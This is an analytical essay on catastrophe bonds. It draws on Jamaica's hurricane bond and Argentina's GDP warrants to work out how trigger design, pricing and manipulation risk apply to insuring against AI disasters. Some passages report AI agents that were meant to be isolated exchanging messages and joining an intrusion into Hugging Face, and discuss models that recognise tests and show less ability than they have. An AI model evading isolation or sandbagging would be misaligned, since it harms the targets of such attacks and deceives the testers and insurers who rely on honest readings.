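Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing when Beryl, a major hurricane, passed just south of the island in July 2024. It paid its full $150 million after another major hurricane, Melissa, struck in October 2025.

The World Bank issued the bond in 2024 to cover four hurricane seasons. The contract divides Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for a storm's central air pressure. Lower pressure usually means stronger winds. A storm triggers a payout if its centre crosses a box while its pressure is at or below that box's threshold. The payout starts at 30% of the principal and rises to 100% as the pressure falls.

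| | Beryl, 2024 | Melissa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central pressure at its closest or at landfall | 959 millibars | 892 millibars |
| Threshold | 950 and 940 in the boxes it crossed | 900 for a full payout in any box |
| Estimated cost to Jamaica | About $200m | $8.8bn of physical damage |
| Payout | $0 | $150m |

The readings for Beryl come from Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, an early analysis in which the storm crossed two boxes. The next box had a threshold of 960, so a slightly different track might have triggered a payment. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024) reports a fund manager's finding that Beryl crossed six boxes without meeting the threshold in any of them. The J$32 billion cost is the national planning institute's figure, quoted in The Gleaner's *Jamaica's economy dips by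 2.8 per cent during July to September 2024* (2024).

Melissa's payout was much harder to dispute. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) reported a landfall pressure of 892 millibars. The Weather Network's *305 km/h*, published after the Center's final report, gives 897, which would still have triggered a full payout. The storm also left the north coast at about 921 millibars, and payouts from several boxes add up. Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa crosses Jamaica cat bond parametric boxes at 892mb* therefore predicted a total loss for investors even without the 900 rule. On 7 November, ten days after landfall, the World Bank (2025) announced that the calculation agent had confirmed the payout. The money covered 1.7% of the physical damage, which the World Bank (2025) estimated at 41% of Jamaica's annual output.

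Critics thought Jamaica's catastrophe bond should have paid out after Hurricane Beryl. Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible CAT Bond Trigger Conditions*, argue that the bond's rigid trigger conditions protect investors and leave Jamaica exposed. George Richardson of the World Bank replied that lower thresholds would make the bond pay more often and attract fewer investors, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024). His colleague Michael Bennett said in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) that the parameter is the central term of the contract, not fine print.

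The Jamaican government agreed with the World Bank. The Ministry of Finance's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* (2024) explains that the government bought the bond for a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall, and that it had other money for smaller storms. Melissa did more than forty times as much damage as Beryl, although the two estimates don't count the same things. The thresholds therefore distinguished between the two storms as Jamaica intended.

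Ahmed and Rambarran suggest adding "soft" triggers, such as a declared state of emergency. Their precedent is a World Bank credit line that uses both kinds of trigger. But a government has to repay a loan, so it gains little by declaring an emergency just to get one. It wouldn't have to repay a bond payout, so investors would be reluctant to let the buyer's own declaration trigger one.

### Step payouts and sliding payouts

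A step payout is all or nothing. If x is the reading, T the threshold and L the limit, the contract pays

L if x ≥ T, and 0 otherwise.

A sliding payout starts at the attachment point A and reaches the limit at the exhaustion point E. Between them, the contract pays

L × (x − A) / (E − A).

Jamaica's bond combines the two. It jumps to a minimum share m as soon as the reading reaches A, and then slides:

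L × [m + (1 − m) × (x − A) / (E − A)].

For air pressure, where a lower reading is worse, the fraction becomes (A − x) / (A − E). Here is how the three formulas would work for a simplified contract with one box, a $150 million limit, an attachment point of 950 millibars and an exhaustion point of 900. The step contract's threshold is 925 millibars, halfway between those two points.

| Pressure (millibars) | Step at 925 | Slide | Slide with a 30% minimum |
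|---|---|---|---|
| 951 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 950 | $0 | $0 | $45m |
| 926 | $0 | $72m | $95.4m |
| 925 | $150m | $75m | $97.5m |
| 900 | $150m | $150m | $150m |

An error of one millibar can change the payout by $150 million under the step design, but never by more than $3 million under the simple slide. With a 30% minimum payout, an error at the attachment point can change the payout by $45 million, so the parties still have reason to dispute the measurement there. The minimum makes sense if a very small payout would be of little use to the buyer.

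A sliding payout scale suits unemployment well. If a $100 million contract started paying at 6.5% unemployment and reached its full limit at 10%, it would pay about $43 million at 8%, and a revision of 0.1 percentage points would change the payout by about $3 million. A sliding scale works less well for a capability score that grows exponentially. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, a scale running from 24 hours to 96 hours would go from no payout to the full limit in only eight months. A sliding scale also doesn't help when a test has stopped giving valid readings.

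To price a sliding contract, the seller needs the chance of reaching each point on the scale. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) gives these figures for the $200 million bond that replaced the 2024 bond after Melissa. Each year there is a 3.86% chance of some payout and a 1.08% chance of a full one, and the expected loss, the average share of principal that investors lose in a year, is 2.48%. If a is the average share paid out when the payout is partial, then

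2.48% = 1.08% + (3.86% − 1.08%) × a,

so a is about 50%. The three published numbers are therefore enough to work out that a typical partial payout is about $100 million.

### Choosing thresholds without a loss history

Ahmed and Rambarran count 23 hurricanes that hit Jamaica between 1950 and 2023, and modellers can simulate thousands more. AI catastrophes have no such record, so the parties have to invent scenarios, estimate how likely they are, and check whether the policy would pay in each one under each possible threshold.

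In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You recommends something similar for parametric contracts in general. She wants actuaries to show the buyer how the trigger behaves in a range of plausible events, where the payout differs from the economic loss, and how likely investors are to lose some or all of their principal. She also wants them to test the data sources and the process for calculating the payout.

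Take the hospital contract again, which pays when a fifth of a region's hospitals have been offline for a set time. The parties could write five scenarios, decide which ones involve damage they want to cover, and ask experts for the yearly chance of each. These numbers are invented:

| Scenario | Time offline | Covered damage? | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software update | 14 hours | No | 6% |
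| Ordinary cloud outage | 36 hours | No | 2% |
| AI-assisted attack, hospitals restore their backups | 30 hours | Yes | 0.5% |
| AI-assisted attack that destroys the backups | 200 hours | Yes | 0.3% |
| AI-assisted attack that secretly alters patient records | None | Yes | 0.2% |

If at most one of these happens in a year, three possible thresholds would perform like this:

| Threshold | Chance of a false payout | Chance of a missed payout |
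|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 8% | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 0.2% |
| 48 hours | 0% | 0.7% |

The 12-hour threshold is clearly worse than the 24-hour one, because it makes more false payouts and catches no more attacks. Choosing between 24 and 48 hours requires a judgement about how bad each error is. Let M and F be the yearly chances of a missed and a false payout, and let c_M and c_F be what each one costs. The best threshold has the lowest value of

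c_M × M + c_F × F.

Moving from 24 to 48 hours removes two percentage points of false payouts and adds half a point of missed ones. The buyer should therefore choose 24 hours if a missed payout is more than four times as bad as a false one, as it probably is for a hospital that can't pay its staff.

Different estimates can easily change this answer. If cloud outages had a 5% chance instead of 2%, a missed payout would have to be ten times as bad as a needless one. The parties can check the chance of an outage against years of records, but they can't do the same for the 0.5% chance of the attack. They should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest estimates any expert gave, and be wary of a threshold that is better only when they use the average estimate.

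Whatever the probabilities, no threshold detects the attack that alters patient records, because the hospitals never go offline. The contract needs another measurement for that attack or has to exclude it explicitly. Finding such gaps is probably the best reason to write scenarios, since it requires imagination rather than accurate forecasts.

The experts also need a reason to answer carefully. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes surveying them with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question, such as how likely a given disaster is within a given time, and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40% of experts choose "above 2%" when the group had predicted 25%, everyone who chose it earns a score of ln(0.40 / 0.25), or about 0.47. People tend to treat their own opinion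 as evidence of what others think, so an expert who holds a view will expect the group to underestimate how common it is. Answering honestly therefore gives an expert the best expected score, provided most of the others are honest too.

Developers would want to understate the risk if a high estimate raised their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and making independent experts the great majority of respondents. The survey for a private contract should also leave out the seller's staff, since they gain from a high estimate. Even honest answers would show only what experts believe, and nobody can yet compare those beliefs with a record of AI catastrophes.

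### Three triggers tested against 2026

Real events are a useful check on invented ones. Consider three contracts in force during 2026, each with a $100 million step payout:

| Trigger | What happened | Payout | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer declares that a model has reached its highest danger level | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September | Yes | None from the declaration itself |
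| An AI system causes a serious security breach in the real world | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Depends on the meaning of "serious" | No public total |
| US unemployment rises above 10% | The rate was 4.0% in November | No | Weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, partly for other reasons |

The declaration would have triggered a payout even though there was no damage to compensate. That would have been a false positive in a contract meant to compensate victims, but not in one meant to pay for prevention.

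The intrusion into Hugging Face is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

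The incident was surely serious in the number of agents involved and the loss of control, but it may not have been serious financially. Neither company appears to have published a dollar figure for the damage, and there is no public evidence of a loss anywhere near the $500 million that the hospital contract requires. A trigger that required only unauthorised access by an AI agent to another company's systems would have paid out, but one that also required $500 million of damage very probably would not have.

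If the contract had expired on 18 July, the attack would have been public, but nobody would yet have attributed it to OpenAI's agents. The clause should use the date of the attack and allow some months for investigators to identify the cause.

The unemployment trigger would have fired in November only if more than 10 million additional people had been looking for work. In the official monthly series, which starts in 1948, the rate has been above 10% in only two periods, during 1982–83 and in the spring and summer of 2020. It reached exactly 10.0% in October 2009, so a trigger set at "above 10%" would not have paid out even at the worst point after the financial crisis. AI caused none of these episodes. A seller would mostly be charging for the risk of recessions and pandemics, and a worker who lost her job to AI in 2026 would have received nothing.

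One year can reveal bad wording, but it's too short to show how likely a catastrophe is. Even if the chance were 50% a year, a year without a catastrophe would be unsurprising. Being 95% confident that the annual chance was below 2% would take about 148 years without a catastrophe, because 0.98 to the power of 148 is about 0.05. That calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but it will change as AI systems change.

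### How much cover $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil nevertheless assume an expected loss of 2% a year. Sellers of catastrophe bonds have to offer investors several times the expected loss, and they suggest a multiple of 4 to 6 because the risk is new and hard to model. They calculate the developers' annual payment as

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the collateral.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the resulting $50 million would support between $357 million and $500 million of collateral. Reti and Weil round the lower figure to $350 million. They think developers could afford the annual payments because these companies already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance.

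Reti and Weil's formula counts the 2% expected loss twice. The multiple is usually defined as the spread divided by the expected loss, as in Artemis' *Elevated multiples and spreads persist in cat bond market*. The spread is what investors earn on top of the interest from the collateral, and it already includes compensation for the expected loss.

| Method | Annual payment | Collateral that $50m a year supports |
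|---|---|---|
| Reti and Weil's formula | 10% to 14% | $357m to $500m |
| Artemis' definition | 8% to 12% | $417m to $625m |

The formula would be right if the multiple applied to the excess spread, the part above the expected loss, which Artemis' *Average catastrophe bond & ILS issuance expected loss and spread by year* charts separately. By Artemis' definition, a payment of 10% to 14% is a multiple of 5 to 7. The top of that range is slightly above 6.87, the quarterly average that Artemis reported as a new high in the third quarter of 2023. The mistake makes the estimate more cautious, which suits a risk that nobody has priced before.

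A fixed multiple of the expected loss is a weak basis for the price. Bodoff and Gan (2021) point out that multiples are smaller for bonds with larger expected losses. One reason may be that investors want some minimum reward for tying up their money and studying an unfamiliar contract, however unlikely a payout is. If they wanted four percentage points for that plus 1.5 times the expected loss, the price would be 5.5% for a bond with an expected loss of 1%, a multiple of 5.5. For a bond with an expected loss of 5%, it would be 11.5%, a multiple of 2.3.

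Jamaica's three bonds show that the multiple can also change when the risk doesn't:

| Year of issue | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.52% | 4.40% | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 1.50% | 7.00% | 4.7 |
| 2026 | 2.48% | 6.75% | 2.7 |

The 2021 and 2026 figures come from the World Bank, and the 2024 figures from Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*. Between 2021 and 2024, the price rose by 59% for almost the same expected loss. The 2024 sale followed a period when sponsors across the market wanted more cover than investors would provide. In 2026 Jamaica paid a slightly lower spread for a bond with a much higher expected loss, soon after investors had lost everything on the previous one. This suggests that investors will come back after a payout if they understood the trigger when they bought, which is encouraging for AI bonds.

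The 2% expected loss is the least certain number in Reti and Weil's estimate. If investors thought it was 10% and still wanted a spread of four times the expected loss, the spread would be 40% and $50 million a year would support only $125 million of cover. Reti and Weil say that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also refuse because they distrusted the wording or couldn't tell what the developer was hiding, and a failed sale wouldn't show which of these reasons was responsible.

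The developers could instead save $50 million a year themselves. They would have $500 million after ten years, before interest, and would keep it if nothing happened. But the bond makes the full amount available from the first day, which matters most if a catastrophe happens before they have saved much. AI is changing so fast that the developers have little reason to count on ten years without a catastrophe.

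Whichever formula is right, the sum is tiny next to the $100 billion of direct damage in Trout and colleagues' scenario. A payout of $500 million would cover 0.5% of that damage, less than a third of the share Jamaica's bond covered after Melissa. Reti and Weil expect the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even a payout of that size would cover at most 5% of the damage.

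At a spread of 8% to 12%, full cover for $100 billion would cost $8 billion to $12 billion a year, if it were available. Sponsors issued a record $11.3 billion of catastrophe bonds in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report Q2 2026* (2026). At that rate, raising $100 billion would take almost nine quarters, even if none of the bonds covered hurricanes. A $500 million bond would not be unusual, since Artemis' *Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report Q1 2026* (2026) describes numerous larger deals in the first quarter.

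### When investors lose twice

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Jamaica has little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably bring down AI companies' shares. Investors who could lose on both the bond and the shares will want a higher spread than they would for a hurricane bond with the same expected loss. Multiples based on past hurricane bonds don't include this extra spread.

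Much of the overlap may be hard to see. Funds that specialise in insurance-linked investments bought 69% of Jamaica's 2026 bond. Such a fund may own no AI shares, but its money comes from clients such as pension funds, which often own many. The fund's manager could see an AI bond as good diversification even though it added to the pension fund's existing exposure to AI.

Reti and Weil's suggested hedge, betting against technology stocks, could cost more than the bond earns. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into the bond and expects AI shares to fall by 40% in a catastrophe. To offset a total loss on the bond, the investor has to bet against $250 million of shares. If there is no catastrophe and the shares rise by 20%, the bet loses $50 million, while the bond's spread brings in $8 million to $12 million. Put options, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price, would limit the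 loss on the bet to the price of the options, but they can be expensive for volatile shares.

Whether the hedge works also depends on the bond's trigger. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might push AI shares down. But a declaration that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability is also news that the technology works, so shares might rise. The investor would then lose $100 million on the bond and perhaps another $50 million on the hedge.

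The collateral has to keep its value in the same circumstances. If a bond's trustee had invested $500 million in AI shares, a 40% fall would leave $300 million when the victims needed the money. Bonds sold by companies that build data centres would be nearly as bad as collateral. Short-term government debt is the obvious choice for a sudden disaster, because investors tend to buy it when they are frightened and the government repays it within months.

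Long-term government bonds are riskier than short-term bills because interest rates would probably rise if AI made the economy grow much faster, and existing bonds would then lose value. A rise from 4% to 6% would cut the price of a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years by about 32%, but that of a three-month bill by only about 0.5%. If workers lost income slowly and might need payments for many years, inflation-linked bonds with a range of repayment dates would protect the purchasing power of those payments.

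No financial asset is safe in every catastrophe. An attack that shut down the payments system could stop a trustee from selling Treasury bills or sending the proceeds to hospitals. After an engineered pandemic, the price of masks might rise tenfold, so $10 million would buy only as many masks as $1 million had before. In these cases, a stockpile of equipment or a contract signed in advance with a manufacturer would help more than a larger payout.

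For Jamaica's cover, the World Bank itself issues the bond and promises the payout under a matching agreement, so Jamaica relies on an institution with the highest credit rating rather than on a separate pool of collateral. A development bank or national treasury could do the same for an AI bond. The payout would depend on that institution's credit, but nobody would have to sell assets during a market panic.

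### Funding in layers

Jamaica planned to pay for storms from several sources and kept its catastrophe bond for the rarest and worst hurricanes. Its Ministry of Finance also had J$4.5 billion in two reserve funds after Hurricane Beryl, up to about J$46 billion of credit from the Inter-American Development Bank, and policies with the regional insurance pool, which paid about $26.6 million.

This order saves money. Suppose Jamaica had wanted its bond to pay an extra $15 million for a storm like Beryl, and such a storm had a 4% chance of happening each year. The expected payout is $600,000 a year, but at the 2024 multiple the extra cover would cost about $2.8 million a year. Over 25 years, Jamaica would pay $70 million and could expect one payout of $15 million. Savings are a much cheaper way to pay for losses of that size, and a bond is more useful for losses too large for savings to cover.

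In a layered scheme, a layer that starts at A and ends at E pays

the smaller of (E − A) and (loss − A),

and nothing if the loss is below A. American nuclear power has used layers since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957: about $500 million of ordinary insurance, then about $13 billion from the industry. Every reactor operator in the country has to contribute to the $13 billion, up to a limit, even if it had nothing to do with the accident, and nobody collects the money until an accident happens. Beyond that, Congress has to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

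CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for AI, in stages, to cover correlated losses too large for private insurers. It would build a federal database of AI incidents as well, since pricing requires data on losses. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers, along with catastrophe bonds and government backstops. With nuclear-sized layers and a $500 million catastrophe bond between the first two, the costs would fall like this:

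| Layer | Losses it covers | Share of a $10bn loss | Share of a $100bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own insurance | First $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Catastrophe bond | Next $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| All developers together | Next $13bn | $9bn | $13bn |
| Government | Everything above $14bn | $0 | $86bn |

The bond is the only layer here that pays based on a measurement, so it might pay nothing even when there are losses. The rules should let the developers' pool cover losses from $0.5 billion upwards if the bond's trigger is not met. If the trigger is met, the bond could pay within days, before the damage has been added up and the pool can pay.

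The nuclear scheme spreads its second layer over more than ninety reactors, so the most owed for each reactor is about $140 million. Five AI developers sharing a layer of about the same size would owe $2.6 billion each. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.25 billion each. By then, falling share prices might have made it hard for them to raise money, and the government might have ordered them to switch off their models. Nuclear operators, by contrast, can usually keep selling electricity after an accident at another company's plant.

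An AI pool would therefore have to collect at least part of the money in advance. Saving $13 billion would take 260 years at $50 million a year, or 13 years at $1 billion a year. During those 13 years, the developers could provide bank guarantees or other collateral for the amount not yet saved.

The government would still bear most of a $100 billion loss, as it probably would without any scheme. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues that governments can't credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster, so they already carry the risk and might as well charge for it. If a $100 billion loss had a 1% chance each year, the government's $86 billion share would have an expected cost of $860 million a year. Giving developers that protection for free would be a large subsidy and would reward them for taking risks whose worst costs fall on taxpayers.

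How the government calculates the fee matters as much as the amount. Nuclear operators paid for government protection at a fixed rate per unit of each plant's maximum power. Trout points out that this gave them no reason to be more careful once they had chosen the plant's size. He would charge AI developers for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. A fee based on computing power alone would have the same problem as the nuclear fee, because a developer could lower the fee by training a smaller model but not by making a large one safer.

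## Preventing manipulation and settling disputes over the figures

Nobody can control a hurricane's air pressure, but developers and governments can influence most of the measures proposed for AI. How hard they try will depend on how much they would benefit from changing the number.

### Who gains from moving the number

Consider a bond with a $500 million limit that pays a public fund when a measure rises. The people involved would want to push the number in these directions:

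| Party | Capability score | Unemployment rate | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor (the fund) | Up, to receive the money | Up | Up |
| Investors | Down, to keep their principal | Down | Down |
| AI developer | Up for publicity, down if a high score raises its fees | Down, to avoid blame for job losses | Down, to avoid fees and competition cases |
| Owner of the test or data | Up for attention, down to keep the test in use | Little direct gain, but the government sets its budget | Whichever way its largest customers prefer |
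| Government | Down, to avoid pressure for new rules | Down before an election, up if it receives the payout | Down if the leading firm is its own |

Some of these motives conflict. A government that sponsors an unemployment bond gains money when unemployment is high but may lose votes. A developer might want a high score when it launches a model and a low one when its insurer sets the premium.

The most that a party would rationally spend on moving the number is

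L × Δp,

where L is the limit and Δp is the change it can make in the chance of a payout. With a $500 million limit, a shift of 10 percentage points is worth $50 million, as much as all five developers together would pay for a year's cover in Reti and Weil's estimate. That is its value to the fund, which would receive the whole payout. An investor who holds 4% of the notes would gain only $2 million from an equal shift in the other direction, so a cap on each investor's holding weakens the motive on that side.

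Cheating has a cost c of its own, and a chance d of discovery followed by a penalty F. It is profitable if

L × Δp > c + d × F.

If the $50 million shift costs $5 million to arrange and auditors catch one attempt in four, the penalty has to exceed $180 million to deter it. A penalty that large could bankrupt a small testing organisation and would be hard to collect. If auditors caught three attempts in four, a $60 million penalty would be enough.

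A sliding payout reduces the gain from small distortions of the reading. If the payment rises evenly from zero at a time horizon of 24 hours to $500 million at 72 hours, each hour is worth about $10 million. With a step payout at 48 hours, moving the reading from 47.9 to 48 hours would be worth the full $500 million. But even with a sliding payout, a party that can move the reading by 20 hours gains more than $200 million. METR's readings for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR scored cheating, so control of the scoring rule could be worth the full $500 million.

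Random error narrows the difference between the two designs. If repeated tests of one model vary with a standard deviation σ of 10 hours, a party that expects a reading right on the step can't be sure of crossing it by adding an hour. The extra hour raises the expected payout by about

L / (σ√(2π)),

or $20 million, which is only twice its value under the slide. A step is most dangerous when somebody can predict the reading almost exactly, for instance because the developer has already run the same test in private.

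### How test scores become distorted

No insurance payout appears to have depended on an AI capability test so far, so the evidence comes from tests that affect developers' reputation and sales. Even these have produced misleading scores.

The most direct way to distort a model's test score is to train it on the test's own questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small open model trained on a mixture of ordinary examples and three copies of six complete benchmarks. It averaged 10.8 percentage points higher on those benchmarks than the same model trained on a similar number of ordinary examples alone. A gain of that size could lift a model with a true score of 72% past an 80% threshold, although it may not carry over to large models.

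*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports newer signs of the same problem. In audits it cites, an agent stated hidden requirements of its tasks, which nobody had given it, in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. The agent kept following those requirements after the task had changed to contradict them, which suggests that it was remembering an old test rather than working out what the task needed. The paper also gave four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks. Some of them then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the options and answers, that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

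*Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. When a test becomes popular, developers also keep the techniques that raise scores on it, so their methods gradually fit the test even if no questions leak. A clause that punished only deliberate cheating would miss much of this contamination and overfitting.

A developer can also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to pick the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of providers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. It identified Meta, Google and Amazon as key beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the site confirmed that a provider can gain an advantage by submitting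 several versions, even identical ones.

Testing several identical versions of a model raises the chance that at least one will cross the threshold by luck. If that chance is 5% in one test, a developer that runs ten independent tests and reports the best result has about a 40% chance of crossing it (1 − 0.95^10). On the $500 million bond, the nine extra tests would be worth about $175 million on average to whoever received the payout.

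These studies all concern scores that are too high. Producing a low score is easier, because someone can submit a weaker version, allow less computing time or supply poor software. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that even a score free of leaked questions can be impossible to interpret if nobody reports the software and effort behind it.

A model can distort a test result if it recognises the test and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use, for example by showing less ability. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest, so penalties for manipulation would not prevent it. The tester should compare the result with the model's record in ordinary work, and the contract should require the developer to hand over any evidence that the model can tell tests from ordinary use.

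### Argentina's growth-linked securities

A change in Argentina's economic statistics led to a judgment of more than a billion euros against its government. After defaulting in 2001, Argentina restructured about $94 billion of debt. Some creditors thought the official growth forecasts were too low. So in 2005 and 2010, the government gave creditors who accepted the new terms an extra security that would pay more if the economy did better than expected.

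*Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Lord Justice Popplewell, 2024) sets out the terms of the euro version. The contract has a table that gives a figure for Argentina's gross domestic product (GDP) for every year to 2034. Holders are paid for a year only if GDP is above that year's figure and has also grown faster than the figures in the table. They then share 5% of the excess, up to a lifetime cap. The national statistics institute, INDEC, publishes the GDP figures and falls under the Ministry of Economy, so the debtor controlled the measurement.

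INDEC originally valued output at 1993 prices. In March 2014 it switched to 2004 prices and changed which goods and services it counted and how. Statistical offices make such updates regularly, and the International Monetary Fund had been pressing for this one because it thought the old method overstated output. The new figures showed that the economy grew by 2.93% in 2013. The table implied growth of 3.22%, so the government announced in December 2014 that it owed nothing.

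The contract had anticipated a change of prices. It multiplied the table's figure for each year by

GDP in the new prices / GDP in 1993 prices.

The government calculated this fraction once, for 2012, and applied it to the whole table. Every figure rose by the same proportion, so the required growth stayed at 3.22%. The holders argued that the fraction had to be recalculated each year. On their reading, the required growth for 2013 was only about 1.38%, which the economy had easily exceeded. The 1.38% figure came from Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the debt restructuring for the government and later appeared as one of its witnesses.

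Let b be the growth in the original table, n the growth in new prices and o the growth in 1993 prices. The holders' version requires n to exceed

(1 + b)(1 + n) / (1 + o) − 1,

which happens exactly when o exceeds b. Their reading therefore kept the 1993 method in force for the life of the security. The 1.38% figure implies that the old method would have shown growth of about 4.8% in 2013.

In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), Mr Justice Picken agreed with the holders. The judgment was for about €1.33 billion, with interest from December 2014, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment against the Republic of Argentina for EUR 1.330 billion* (2023). The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina rejected by UK Supreme Court in US$1.5-billion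 bond case*.

The holders had also accused the government of producing the new figures in bad faith. Picken left that question undecided because the holders had already won, so the case does not prove manipulation. An honest update would have changed the payment just as much. For 2008, Popplewell notes, growth was 6.76% under the old method and 3.10% under the new one, and each country decides when to update and which year's prices to use.

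The dispute continued after the holders won. The Court of Appeal held that Argentina had to keep publishing figures in 1993 prices, and Argentina has since produced them for 2014 to 2024. In March 2026 the holders returned to court, complaining that Argentina had not followed the old method closely enough. *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026), issued by their lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, says that the new series starts 12.5% below the level the court had found for 2013. The holders claim a further €1.58 billion for three later years, and say that about €1.6 billion of the first judgment remains unpaid. In June, Maza's *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (2026) described a deal with other creditors as removing an obstacle to talks.

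An appeal court upheld the dismissal of similar claims that several hedge funds had brought in New York, because the contract restricts lawsuits by individual holders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Lose Appeal Over Argentine GDP-Linked Securities* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026) reports that the funds filed again in January 2026, saying they had now met the contract's conditions for suing. These include a written request to the trustee from at least 25% of the bondholders.

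### Keeping the test questions secret

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but *Benchmark Contamination* warns that this prevents only one way of inflating a score. An agent with internet access might still find the answers during the test. The questions can also stop being secret after one use, because a model that runs on its developer's computers leaves them in the developer's logs. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a recent publication date doesn't establish that a test is uncontaminated.

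Testers could prepare a sealed reserve of tasks before the bond goes on sale and use each task only once. If each round needs 50 tasks that each take an expert 40 hours, and a tester times three experts on every task at $100 an hour, wages come to $600,000 a round. Six rounds over a three-year bond would cost $3.6 million, plus the cost of writing the tasks. That is expensive for a test but small compared with a $50 million incentive to cheat. Because the tasks are sealed, investors can't check whether they measure what the contract specifies, so an independent reviewer should read a sample in confidence.

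Hard questions are generally safer than easy ones. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer people see them. The contract could therefore base the reading on the hardest tasks, but using fewer tasks makes the score less precise.

The contract also needs a rule for questions that leak anyway. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which marks every leaked question as wrong. A model that answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, including ten that leaked, would score 75. This is a sensible warning to somebody choosing a model, but in a contract, a developer that wanted a low score could get one by training on the questions. Replacing leaked questions with new ones from the reserve removes that incentive.

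### Combining several readings

If three testers measure the same model and the contract uses the middle result, someone trying to manipulate the result has to influence at least two of them. The middle result also reduces the effect of honest mistakes. If each tester has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that a model has crossed the threshold, and their errors are independent, the middle result is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. Averaging the three would give less protection, because moving one result by 30 hours would move the average by 10 hours.

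Three testers cost more than one and may take longer to report. They are also less independent than they look if they all rely on software or access from the developer.

Averaging over time weakens a temporary distortion. If officials hold down the unemployment rate by 0.6 points for one month before an election, the three-month average falls by only 0.2 points. Averaging also causes delay, which is worse for a measure that grows quickly. If a time horizon doubles every four months, the average of today's reading and the one from four months ago is 25% below today's.

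### Freezing the method and replacing it

Economists had foreseen Argentina's problem. Popplewell cites a 2004 paper that recommended ignoring revisions to GDP after a set date. A White House paper from the same year suggested that governments keep a separate series, calculated with the old method, until the contracts expired. Either rule prevents a party from changing the payout by changing the statistics. However, the old method becomes less accurate as the economy changes, and someone has to keep calculating figures with it. The dispute over Argentina's reconstructed figures shows how hard it can be to restart a method after dropping it.

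An AI test becomes outdated much sooner than a method of calculating GDP, so the contract has to specify whether to convert the threshold to the successor test once or repeatedly. Argentina and its creditors disagreed over essentially the same question. Suppose the time horizons of several models are 1.5 times as long on the new test as on the old one. A single conversion would permanently raise the attachment point from 24 hours to 36. With repeated conversion, if the calculation agent found a year later that the ratio had risen to 2, the attachment point would rise to 48 hours. A reading of 40 hours would then trigger a payment under the first rule but not the second.

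Argentina's prospectus included an example of how the adjustment worked, but the courts found that it favoured neither side. An AI contract should include worked examples for the year in which the test changes and for the year after.

A contract needs a backup source in case data are missing, as they are for the October 2025 unemployment rate. But if the backup usually gives a lower reading, anyone who wants a low reading has an incentive to make the main source fail. A developer could do this by refusing to give a tester access. The contract could specify that the highest reading any tester has obtained applies in that case, although the parties might then argue about who caused the gap.

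### The calculation agent, auditors and insiders

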